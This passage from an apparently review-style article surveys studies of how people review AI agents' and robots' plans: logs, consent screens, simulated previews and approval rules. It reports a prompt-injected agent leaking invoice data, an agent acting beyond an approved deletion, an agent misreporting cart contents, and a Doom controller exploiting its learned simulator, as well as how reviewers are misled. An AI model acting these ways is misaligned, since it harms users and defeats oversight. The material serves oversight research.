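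The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After Ghosh and colleagues adjust for differences between participants and tasks, the estimated accuracy is 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with none and 58% with the what-if question. This reverses the order in the main results, yet they describe the two as consistent. The tasks with planted errors also switch from lower accuracy to higher. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the adjusted model, but the published text doesn't show whether this happened. If it did, the assumptions question may have helped more than the main test suggests, and if it didn't, the question may have done harm.

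The what-if question comes closest to a preview because it asks reviewers to imagine what would happen if the plan changed. Interviewees often said it made them think harder, but many used it to re-check the plan's logic instead of tracing consequences. This fits He and Lim's view that people find consequences hard to simulate. A world model could predict them instead, though the experiment can't show that people would use those predictions well.

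Participants also had the finished draft in front of them, so they could see the plan's outcome, but their feedback was still less accurate when the work contained an error. A summary with something missing can look good until someone compares it with the original. In a separate set of 12 interviews, both questions often led people to return to source documents they had skimmed or ignored. To prompt the same check, a preview may need to show the predicted outcome beside the user's request and the relevant files.

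People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. Developers who ask users which preview they like best could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

### Faster review, more confident mistakes

A log gives the reviewer actual events to check, but it can be very long. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists the agent's steps with short summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

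In the opening study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the affected participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In another task, the agent logged three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

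The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

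In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
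| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't print the counts in the second row, but they can be calculated from its averages. The new interface did not help participants catch more mistakes. Its slightly higher overall score came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary log. Participants who missed a mistake were more certain that there was none when they used the new interface.

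These effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks added to people's confidence, which is plausible. A preview could have the same effect if the same model made the plan and predicted its outcome.

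These participants reviewed finished work. They could check it by searching the web, and some redid the whole task. The office manager can't check the deletion by redoing it, because it hasn't happened yet.

### Stating the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a decision closer to the one a preview is meant to support. Participants approved or denied an action before it ran, and some saw an explicit statement of its consequence.

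Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name looks harmless. The reviewer can recognise the violation only if she knows how the agent made the file.

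Deleting mirror_old poses the same problem because the danger comes from a link that the request doesn't show. Hossain and colleagues propose a remedy called the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*. Its screen quotes the user's original restriction, gives the exact action, and describes the combined effect in plain words. For the invoice attachment, the reviewer would read that the file came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. She can open the recorded events behind that statement, but the screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rule.

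The study compared the ledger with three simpler screens. Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen, and each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The actual file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
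| Full log | Also the user's restriction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the bare prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 when the ledger put the same facts together. A preview should therefore be tested against a full log, since beating a bare prompt is much easier.

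The last improvement is uncertain. After adjustment for task type, workflow length and differences between participants, the ledger's effect was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8, meaning that under the researchers' statistical model there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in that range. The ledger may prevent a large share of unsafe approvals, have no effect, or slightly increase them. Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. They answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% compared with 76.7%), but that difference is also uncertain.

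Approvals of legitimate requests fell at each step, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so the extra caution evidently affected some harmless requests. The log and the ledger differed by only two requests out of 120, which is too small a difference to interpret.

Participants saw consequences taken from scripted records of what the agent had done, not from a learned simulator, so the information was correct by design. The experiment therefore tests how well people decide when they have accurate information about consequences. Participants still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. A perfect simulator with a similar screen might do no better, at least with similar reviewers.

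Some violations depended on several connected steps, such as when the agent had copied a file from another file built from restricted data. For these, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a history too much, and that reviewers may need to see the intermediate steps. Reviewers could have the same problem when an interface shows only the final state of a long rollout.

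### If a program has to find the consequence

In practice, a program has to find the consequences before anyone can read about them. The ledger's program records the calls the agent makes, not the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the program also records everything that went into it. If report.csv draws on raw invoice rows and a list of suppliers, it inherits the history of both, even if the agent copied nothing from one of them.

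Before a consequential action, the program compares the projected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The "unknown" result is important because missing records could otherwise be mistaken for evidence of safety.

Hossain and colleagues tested this program separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. If this detection rate and the volunteers' 75.8% catch rate with the ledger carried over to real use, and reviewers caught nothing that the program failed to detect, they would stop about 68% of violations (0.892 × 0.758 ≈ 0.68), compared with the 67.5% that volunteers stopped using the full log. Imperfect detection could therefore eliminate the ledger's advantage, although reviewers would probably catch some of the remaining violations, especially if the screen marked gaps in the evidence.

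The program's accuracy depends on its records and the user's own restriction. It detected 86% of violations that developed over several steps when its records were complete, and 64% when some were missing. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning that an action looks sensitive is a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user wanted to prevent.

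When the program could block actions without asking anyone, it reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 52 in 120 runs to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. Both agents in this test were small language models, and the attacks were scripted. Still, a plan preview has to offer some benefit over automatic checks as well as over better prompts. If a rule can reliably stop raw invoices from leaving the company, reviewers shouldn't have to look for them in a preview.

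A world model would be useful when records and rules can't establish what an action will do, for example when nobody knows how an unfamiliar program will respond. But its predictions would be weaker evidence than a recorded event. Reviewers can use the ledger to trace where the invoice rows entered the file, but they may have no evidence for a simulator's prediction beyond the prediction itself.

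### What an approval rate can't reveal

Half of the requests in the ledger experiment were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were, and the volunteers behaved the same way, they would approve about 91% of all requests with the bare prompt and 85% with the ledger. Neither figure measures how many of the unsafe requests they would approve.

If 99% of an agent's requests should be approved, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, while a reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading would approve them all and still be right 99% of the time. A high approval rate in a developer's usage data therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are careful or aren't reviewing at all. To find out, the developer would have to know which requests were bad, perhaps by planting harmless test cases among the real ones.

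Because unsafe requests are rare, caution also blocks many legitimate requests for each unsafe one it stops, as it did with SeerGuard. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, reviewers would approve 55 of those with the bare prompt and 24 with the ledger. But they would refuse about 1,400 legitimate requests with the ledger, compared with 825 with the bare prompt. That is roughly 19 more refusals of legitimate requests for each additional unsafe request stopped.

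Real reviewers would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, and they cite earlier research in which people came to accept consent boxes by habit. The volunteers in their own study made only 12 decisions each, and half of those decisions involved something unsafe.

### When to interrupt

Reading the ledger took a median of 33 seconds. At that speed, an agent that asked for permission 100 times a day would take up 55 minutes of its user's day. *When Should Users Check?*, a 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues, treats how often to ask for confirmation as a decision theory problem, weighing the burden of each check against its expected benefit.

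Let p be the probability that an action is bad, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L the loss if it goes ahead. Let t be the cost of the review, f the share of good actions that reviewers wrongly refuse, and K the cost of each such refusal. Asking is worthwhile if

p·c·L > t + (1 − p)·f·K

The ledger's results are c = 0.758, f = 0.142 and t = 0.55 minutes. If 1 action in 100 is bad and a wrong refusal wastes five minutes, the right-hand side is about 1.25 minutes, so the agent should ask only if a bad action would take more than about 165 minutes to fix. It should ask before deleting the finance spreadsheets if rebuilding them would take ten hours, but go ahead with changing some folder names if a mistake would take ten minutes to undo.

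The formula treats c as fixed, which is optimistic. A manager who is often asked about folder names may start clicking "approve" automatically, and c will then be lower when the agent asks about the spreadsheets. Unnecessary questions can therefore weaken later reviews as well as take time to answer.

For work that can be undone, the agent also has to decide how many steps to take between checks. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability p, that redoing a step takes r minutes, and that a check always finds the mistake. If the agent checks after every k steps, a mistake will on average spoil about half of them. For small p, the cost per step is roughly

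t/k + p·r·k/2

which is lowest when k = √(2t/(p·r)). With t = 0.55, r = 2 and a 5% error rate, the agent should check about every three steps. With a 1% error rate, it should check about every seven. An irreversible step needs its own decision, whatever the interval, and the review has to come before it.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study liked it when the agent interrupted to ask about something they had left unclear, and two suggested grouping such questions into a single interruption. When the agent asked them to approve an action, several wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting it. A preview could meet both requests by showing several connected decisions at once and letting the user comment on the result.

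### Approval has to match the action that runs

Reviewing a plan is wasted effort if the agent then does something else. Nick Davidov approved the deletion of temporary files, but he says he lost his family photographs when the agent renamed something without his approval.

A written plan is especially imprecise about what the agent will do, because the agent still has to turn its sentences into actions. Someone who approves "book a morning flight to Amsterdam", for example, hasn't approved a particular flight. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the plan had the highest quality rating and found that the result was wrong in 235. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right actions but got at least one detail wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

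The ledger ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and a program outside the agent enforces that match. If any of those details change, the action needs another check. Hossain and colleagues cite Yang Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026), which examines how the action a coding agent executes can differ from the one its user approved.

An action can match the tool, file name and recipient that the reviewer approved and still have the consequence the user prohibited. Suppose the reviewer approves sending report.csv while it contains only totals, and the agent then writes the raw invoice rows into the file before sending it. The approval should therefore include a fingerprint of the file's contents, which is a short code that is computed from the data and changes when the data change.

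A plan with several steps needs more than this, because one step can make the next one safe. The office manager approved a plan that removes the link from mirror_old and then deletes the folder. If the first step fails because the agent lacks permission to remove the link, the deletion will still match what she approved, but it will destroy the spreadsheets. Her approval depended on the preview's prediction that the link would be gone, so the program that runs the plan has to confirm this before it allows the deletion.

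## PerceptTwin and related studies: people watch a plan being simulated

The volunteers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger read a sentence describing an action's consequences. A simulator can show those consequences by running the plan in a copy of the robot's surroundings. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (*PerceptTwin*, 2026) built such copies automatically and tested whether watching a simulated run helped people predict which plans would fail. Their experiment is closer to a plan preview than the studies of prompts and logs are. However, their simulator uses hand-written rules instead of learned ones, and they don't report running the plans on a real robot.

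### From a scan of a room to a simulation

A robot first scans its surroundings, and a mapping program called ConceptGraphs turns the scan into a *semantic map*, a list of the objects there. Each entry has a description in words, pictures of the object, and a *point cloud*, the set of points in space that the robot's sensors measured on its surface. PerceptTwin then builds a simulation from the map:

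1. It obtains a 3D model of each object, either by searching a library for a close match or by generating a new model from the robot's pictures.
2. It places each model where the robot saw the object, by fitting it to the point cloud.
3. A language model guesses what the robot can do with each object, choosing from a fixed list of skills such as picking up, opening and slicing.
4. Hand-written *preconditions* determine when the robot can use each skill. To open a fridge it must be nearby with its hand free, and to slice an onion it must be holding something that cuts.

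AI2-THOR, an existing simulator of household scenes, runs the plan. If s is the current state and a is the next action, the simulator computes

s′ = T(s, a) if the preconditions of a hold in s

and otherwise stops with an error. T does the job of the world model f, but programmers wrote it.

| Part | Learned? |
|---|---|
| Recognising and describing the objects | Yes |
| Finding or generating the 3D models | Yes |
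| Placing the models | No, a geometric fitting procedure |
| Guessing what the robot can do with each object | Yes, a language model |
| Preconditions | No, written by hand |
| Moving objects and updating the state | No, an ordinary simulator |

PerceptTwin's mistakes come mostly from errors in how it represents the room's contents. The library search once supplied a pickup truck in place of a minivan. In another scene, Gauthier and colleagues relabelled a plastic toy in the map as a bomb, and the simulation treated it as one. If the robot never saw what was inside a cupboard, the simulation won't include it.

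For a scene of about 30 objects, finding models in the library took about five minutes on an ordinary workstation, while generating them took about an hour with a powerful graphics processor. Gauthier and colleagues used the generated models for the study with people because people need to recognise what they are looking at.

### Impossible steps and wrong results

The 93 participants predicted whether a robot's plan would succeed. They saw a picture of the scene and either a video of the point cloud from several angles or a video of the plan running in PerceptTwin. The study used five plans in three scenes.

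| Scene | Plan | What happened in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Reorder a tower | Every step ran and the result was right |
| Blocks | Reorder a tower | Every step ran but the result was wrong |
| Blocks | Pick up all the blocks before putting any down | The robot has only one arm |
| Cones | Put a tall cone on a dumpster | The robot is too short |
| Kitchen | Put a mug in the fridge | The robot tried to open the fridge with the mug in its hand |

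Gauthier and colleagues call the last three *consistency* questions, because the plan contains a step the robot can't carry out. The two questions about plans that ran to the end are *logic* questions.

Accuracy rose in both categories with the simulated run, but only the rise for consistency questions was statistically significant. The paper reports that rise as up to 18%. Its text gives no separate figure for the logic questions and no p-value for either category. The abstract on the *PerceptTwin* project website gives 8% instead of 18%, without explanation.

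It is also unclear whether the 18% is a rise in percentage points or a relative rise. If 60% of answers were right with the point cloud, accuracy would rise to 78% in the first case and about 71% in the second.

The significant result is less impressive because PerceptTwin can display an explicit error message when a plan breaks a precondition. Gauthier and colleagues expected a strong effect for that reason. A participant who reads that the robot's hand is full doesn't need to judge an outcome. A third group, given the error message without the simulated run, would have shown how much the video contributed.

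All three consistency plans also failed, so a participant who always predicted failure would have scored 100% on them and 50% on the logic questions. A display that simply made people more pessimistic could therefore produce a gain on the consistency questions and little on the logic questions. The error messages are a simpler explanation for the gain, but three failing plans can't show whether people would also reject sound ones.

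The logic questions are closer to the office manager's problem, since every step in her plan runs and the harm is in the result. For these questions the study used two plans, both about one tower of blocks, so it provides weak evidence for or against a useful effect and could easily have missed one.

The right answers also came from the simulator's rules. Someone who thought the robot could nudge the fridge open while holding the mug would have been marked wrong, even if a real robot could do it. The study therefore measures how well people predict the simulator, which is the same as predicting the robot only if the rules are right.

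Even so, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that reviewers in the kitchen example read "pick up" as an action for someone with two hands, although they knew that the robot had one arm. Most people can hold a mug in one hand and open the fridge with the other. The language models that wrote plans for PerceptTwin made similar mistakes, perhaps because they learned from text written by people. If the planner and the reviewer have the same blind spot, a simple rule about what the robot can do with its hand full will help, while reading the plan carefully won't help much.

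### What the planners gained from the simulator

In a separate experiment, three versions of GPT-5 wrote plans, received feedback from the simulator, and could revise them up to five times. Each model attempted five tasks five times each, for 25 runs per model.

| Planner | First plan succeeded | After feedback | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% | 64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% | 40 |
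| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% | 12 |

The average gain is 38.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as an improvement of about 39%. The relative increase is larger, since GPT-5 succeeded 3.7 times as often after feedback. For the reasons above, the 39% can't be compared with the 18% for people.

Some of the gain may come from more attempts. Gauthier and colleagues compared each model's first plan with its last and did not test retries without feedback. They also measured success in the same simulator that supplied the feedback.

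The feedback was more informative than a video. It included error messages and comments from a second language model, the *judge*, which received the user's request and a list of what had changed between the start and end of the run. When a plan left a bell pepper on top of a cooler instead of inside it, the judge identified the mistake from the list. It also flagged plans in which the robot used a knife within about 0.75 metres of a person. The hardest task was to slice two vegetables and put them in the cooler, which needed at least 17 steps. On that task, GPT-5's success rate rose from zero to four in five.

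The judge sometimes added requirements nobody had asked for. In one task, it twice rejected a tower of blocks because the tower wasn't inside a box. But Gauthier and colleagues checked its final verdicts by hand and found them accurate, apart from some confusion between "unsafe" and "incorrect" in the bomb scene.

A list of changes might suit human reviewers too, though the study with people tested only PerceptTwin's video. The video can show that a robot has moved an onion but not that the robot has sliced it, because changes to an object's condition appear only in the text. For the shared folder, a list of changes would name the missing spreadsheets.

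### Polaris: looking ahead before a real robot moves

An earlier study let people inspect a predicted plan, change it, and then watch a robot carry it out. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a tablet program in which the user specifies goals, such as "the plate is in the cupboard", and a planner works out the actions. Its *Plan Visualizer* shows the actions on a map of the room, and clicking on an action shows the state of the world predicted to follow it.

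Nothing in this prediction is learned. People write down what each action requires and changes, and a standard planning program does the rest.

In the study, participants washed a cup and a plate while a robot brought them the dirty dishes and put the clean ones away. They had ten minutes to write the program. Of the 32 people whose data Porfirio and colleagues analysed, 17 had the visualizer and 15 did not.

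Porfirio and colleagues measured plan quality in three ways, and only *human effort* differed significantly. This is the smallest number of actions a person would have to take for the whole job to succeed, and it was lower with the visualizer (p = 0.017). The test was one-tailed, meaning it looked only for an improvement, and they report no correction for testing several measures. Multiplying the p-value by three, for the three quality measures, would give 0.051.

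Eight of the 17 people with the visualizer produced a correct or nearly correct plan, compared with six of the 15 without it. The robot's behaviour matched expectations slightly better in the group with the visualizer, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.082, again one-tailed).

One reason for the modest effect is that some people barely used the preview. Four of the 17 never opened it, or opened it without scrolling or clicking, and their plans met an average of 0.75 of the task's four objectives. Eight used it to check their work or fix errors, and their plans met an average of 3.6. That contrast overstates the benefit, because Porfirio and colleagues considered plan quality when describing these groups, and people who were familiar with robots did better anyway. Among those who had the preview, more frequent use was associated with a closer match to expectations (a correlation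 of 0.83), but people who understood the system may have used the preview more.

The preview could have helped people catch a common mistake in the task, which was failing to make the robot wait until the clean dishes were on the drying rack. Without this wait, the robot later looked for a dish on the countertop, where the dish still was according to its plan, and stopped. The visualizer would presumably have shown the robot delivering a dirty plate and immediately taking it back, so someone who looked closely could have noticed that nobody had washed it.

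Porfirio and colleagues recommend that feedback appear as soon as the user changes the program, without the user having to open it. An approval screen should likewise show the predicted outcome from the start.

### Spoken corrections without a preview

Polaris users changed the plan by editing goals on a screen. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) lets people correct a robot's plan by speaking. The system derives a plan from one video of a person doing the task and translates it into short labels, such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°". A language model revises the plan after each comment, and the robot moves only when the user sends the final version.

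Ten people used the system to extend a plan that cleaned only part of a tray. They made 24 requests and were satisfied with 17 of the revisions, partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three. After a bad revision, they could restore the previous plan and rephrase the request. All ten ended up with a plan that cleaned the tray.

This study has a real loop of language feedback, revision and execution, but no simulated outcome or comparison group. Another test suggests where a simulation would help. Merlo and colleagues gave the language model 20 requests to change how much water a robot poured, and it handled 17 correctly. One request, "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", called for more water, but the model reduced the angle of the jug and so poured less. A user reading "−60°" in place of "−90°" might well miss the mistake. A picture of a half-empty glass would make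 it obvious, if the simulator could predict how much water flows at each angle. Merlo and colleagues mention a simulator as a possible addition.

### Foresee: previews for people's own actions

The images in PerceptTwin come from a simulator with fixed rules. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested images and videos from generative models, but these previews guided people who were doing a task themselves, so there was no agent's plan to approve.

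Participants wore a headset that overlaid instructions on their view of the task. Suppose someone is about to draw a sun in a digital landscape. An ordinary instruction tells her to create a new layer, a separate sheet she can move without disturbing the rest of the picture. Foresee adds a "What if …?" question and a picture of what goes wrong if she draws on the background. It also compares alternative methods and gives an overview of later steps.

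Foresee's generator illustrates consequences more than it predicts them, because the plan, including the steps where mistakes are likely, had been reviewed before anyone used the system. Also, when a user looks ahead to a later step, Foresee generates the preview from the present scene, not from a predicted intermediate state, so its overview is not a rollout.

In the main study, 24 people each did a painting task, a survival game and a cocktail recipe. Each person did one task with basic guidance, one with generated video added, and one with the full Foresee system. Sun and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and found that neither performance nor understanding differed significantly between the three conditions. They found differences only in exploratory analyses of the painting task, with eight people in each condition.

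| Painting task | Basic guidance | With generated video | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed without a recorded error | 47.1% | 62.5% | 82.7% |
| Score on a quiz afterwards | 66.7% | 54.2% | 75.2% |

Foresee beat basic guidance on error-free steps (adjusted p = 0.004) but did not significantly beat generated video. Since Foresee includes the same kind of video, we can't tell from this result whether showing consequences helped. On the quiz, Foresee significantly beat only generated video (p = 0.037), and that difference is no longer significant when the correction covers the quiz comparisons for all three tasks (p = 0.111). In the survival game, Foresee had the lowest average quiz score of the three conditions, though not significantly.

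People again overlooked previews. In a pilot study with six people, the first four had to press a button to explore the wrong outcome, and only one did so, once. Sun and colleagues then kept the picture always in view, and both remaining participants checked it before acting. Still, one person in the main study saw no connection between the picture and their own problem and wanted to know which setting to change. In the game, many people followed the boxes and arrows to the next target and ignored the text and video that explained its purpose.

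Foresee also required people to choose between two methods at certain points, which partly tests He and Lim's proposal to show several futures. Some participants felt more in control, but others couldn't see why the choice mattered, and one chose arbitrarily.

The participants' accounts of errors in the generated video are the part of the study most useful for plan previews. Everyone interviewed said they understood the action despite the errors. One person saw a lid open in an unnatural way and used common sense to work out what to do. Another noticed that the video pointed to the wrong place and used an earlier example to find the right one. One participant checked the images against the text and the real objects, while another trusted the system by default.

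This tolerance helps when people act with their own hands, because they perform the corrected action, but it could be dangerous when they approve a robot's plan. A reviewer who sees an odd movement may assume the video is slightly wrong, mentally correct it, and approve a movement that the robot will reproduce exactly.

Some participants also matched the picture without understanding what it implied. A sun on its own layer and a sun on the background look the same until someone tries to move one. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest showing a later operation that reveals the difference. For the shared folder, the preview could run Friday's finance report after the deletion, since nothing in the tidy folder shows that the report will fail.

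### When the video is the robot's plan

Robots can already follow generated videos. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a photograph and an instruction such as "Open this door" and generates a video of a hand doing the task. Other programs then reconstruct the hand's movement in three dimensions and convert it into robot movements.

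A reviewer could watch such a video, which is generated from the instruction and shows the task being done. The robot's actions are derived afterwards, whereas a rollout starts from the actions and predicts their result. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* includes both kinds by treating the instruction as a high-level action. The difference matters for approval because the video can't show an error made in converting it into robot movements.

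Chen and colleagues also removed failed robot attempts from the training data, so the model had few failures to learn from. They adjusted the training clips to human speed, so the video doesn't show how fast the robot will move.

The test of the planner used 100 everyday tasks collected from outside participants, with four videos generated for each. Annotators judged that the hand touched the right object in 87.3% of the videos, completed the task with plausible motion in 59.3%, and did so without any visible flaw in 44.0%. Like ReQueST's contractors, the annotators rated generated behaviour but did not decide whether any of it should be executed.

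Their ratings suggest that a reviewer who always chose the best of the four videos would raise the rate from 59.3% to 82%, the share of tasks for which at least one video showed the task completed. Generating one video takes several minutes, so a short review would add little to the wait.

However, a good video doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. On a separate set of tasks, a robot with a humanlike hand succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts, and one with a two-finger gripper succeeded in 14 of 40 on its standard tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute some failures to errors in reconstructing the scene and the hand. The robot also follows the planned movements without adjusting to what happens.

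Two more recent papers also keep human judgement separate from execution. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026), people and a model rated generated videos of manipulation, and robots replayed generated actions in a separate test. *Entangle* (2026) describes a robot that followed a video generated by Seedance to push a pen holder forward and then gather three pens. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which people approved or corrected a generated video of a robot's plan before the robot carried out the plan.

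Such a study would need to include plans that look right only when a person performs them. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that people read "pick up" as a two-handed action even when they know the robot has one arm, a video of human hands opening the fridge could encourage the same mistake.

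## The Doom agent that exploited its own simulator

The prediction errors described so far were mostly accidents, such as a lid that opened oddly in a generated video. An agent that searches for the plan with the best predicted result creates a worse problem, because it tends to find plans that the simulator gets wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The best-known example comes from a 2018 experiment with the video game Doom.

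### Monsters that never fired

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of one Doom level. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

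The world model learned from 10,000 recordings of random play. As in ReQueST, it predicted compressed versions of the frames, and it also predicted whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a very small controller to choose moves that kept the player alive as long as possible in the simulated game.

In early trials, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it vanish. Nobody can do this in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

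Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. First, the world model was approximate and couldn't keep the number of monsters right, so some moves led to events that the game's rules forbid. This usually happened in situations unlike those in the recordings. Second, the controller received the world model's internal memory as an input, which they compare to seeing inside the game engine, so the search could find moves that pushed this memory into a state without fireballs.

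### What temperature did

The world model gives probabilities for several possible next states, and a program draws one of them. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises the weight w of each possibility to the power 1/τ and rescales the results:

pₖ = wₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ^(1/τ)

As an invented example, suppose the model gives a weight of 0.9 to a monster holding its fire and 0.1 to it firing. The monster fires in 10% of draws at τ = 1, about 13% at τ = 1.15, about 1% at τ = 0.5, and fewer than one in a billion at τ = 0.1. A low temperature can therefore practically remove an unlikely event from a simulation.

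Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player moving at random scored 210, so the controller with the best simulated score had learned nothing useful. *World Models*, a longer version of the paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters fail to fire whatever the player does. Almost any policy would have scored very well in the simulator without needing a trick, so this row is the most striking in the table but not the clearest case of exploitation.

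At 1.15 the simulated game was harder than the real one, with fireballs that moved less predictably. Tricks that depended on a particular error became unreliable, and the controller had to learn to dodge. At 1.30 the extra randomness made learning harder and the real score fell.

This remedy has two drawbacks for previewing plans. Designers can find the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game, where dying does no harm. The simulator that trained the best player also underestimated that player's score in the real game by an average of 174 steps, and the player sometimes died in the simulator for no visible reason. A review system might need a noisier simulator for finding plans and a more accurate one for showing them to reviewers.

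Someone who watched the simulated game at a temperature of 0.1 would have seen the player wander about for a minute while the monsters did nothing. No single frame might look wrong, because the error is that the monsters never shoot. A reviewer who knew Doom would ask why, but one who didn't could easily have approved the policy. A fireball that vanishes in mid-air is easier to question. In the office example, a preview with the same kind of error would show mirror_old disappearing and nothing else changing, just as it would for a harmless deletion.

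### Which errors can mislead a planner

A simulator can be wrong without leading the agent to a worse choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this precise. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the real rules, and J′(π) the average under the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

In other words, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. An error that raises every policy's score by the same amount doesn't count, because it doesn't change the ranking.

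The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Every model reverses the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. The theorem is a reason to test a planner, but it doesn't show that the planner will fail, because it doesn't establish how many pairs a model reverses or whether a search would find them. For a weaker version of the definition, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which planners can avoid exploitation.

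Deciding whether to approve a plan requires comparing it with doing nothing, which often has an easily predicted outcome. If a simulator misses the same harm in every plan that deletes something from a folder, it may rank those plans correctly against each other but still wrongly rank them all above leaving the folder alone.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Choosing the plan with the highest score tends to select one whose value is overestimated, even when the simulator has no bias. Suppose an agent compares n plans that all have true value v, and the world model scores plan i as v + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan with the largest error then gets the highest score.

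All n errors are below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The average error of the chosen plan is therefore

E[max eᵢ] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figure would be about 2.6 for the 128 action sequences that ReQueST's planner compared in the arena with the apples. This is much less of a problem for an agent that drafts three plans in words than for a planner that tries thousands of sequences.

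If the plans also differ in true value, searching can still pay. When the true values have a standard deviation of 1 too, the best-scoring plan of ten is overrated by 1.54/√2 ≈ 1.09 on average, and it is better than the average plan by the same amount. Half of its apparent advantage is real. In general the real share is

σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

where σᵥ is the spread of the true values and σₑ the spread of the errors.

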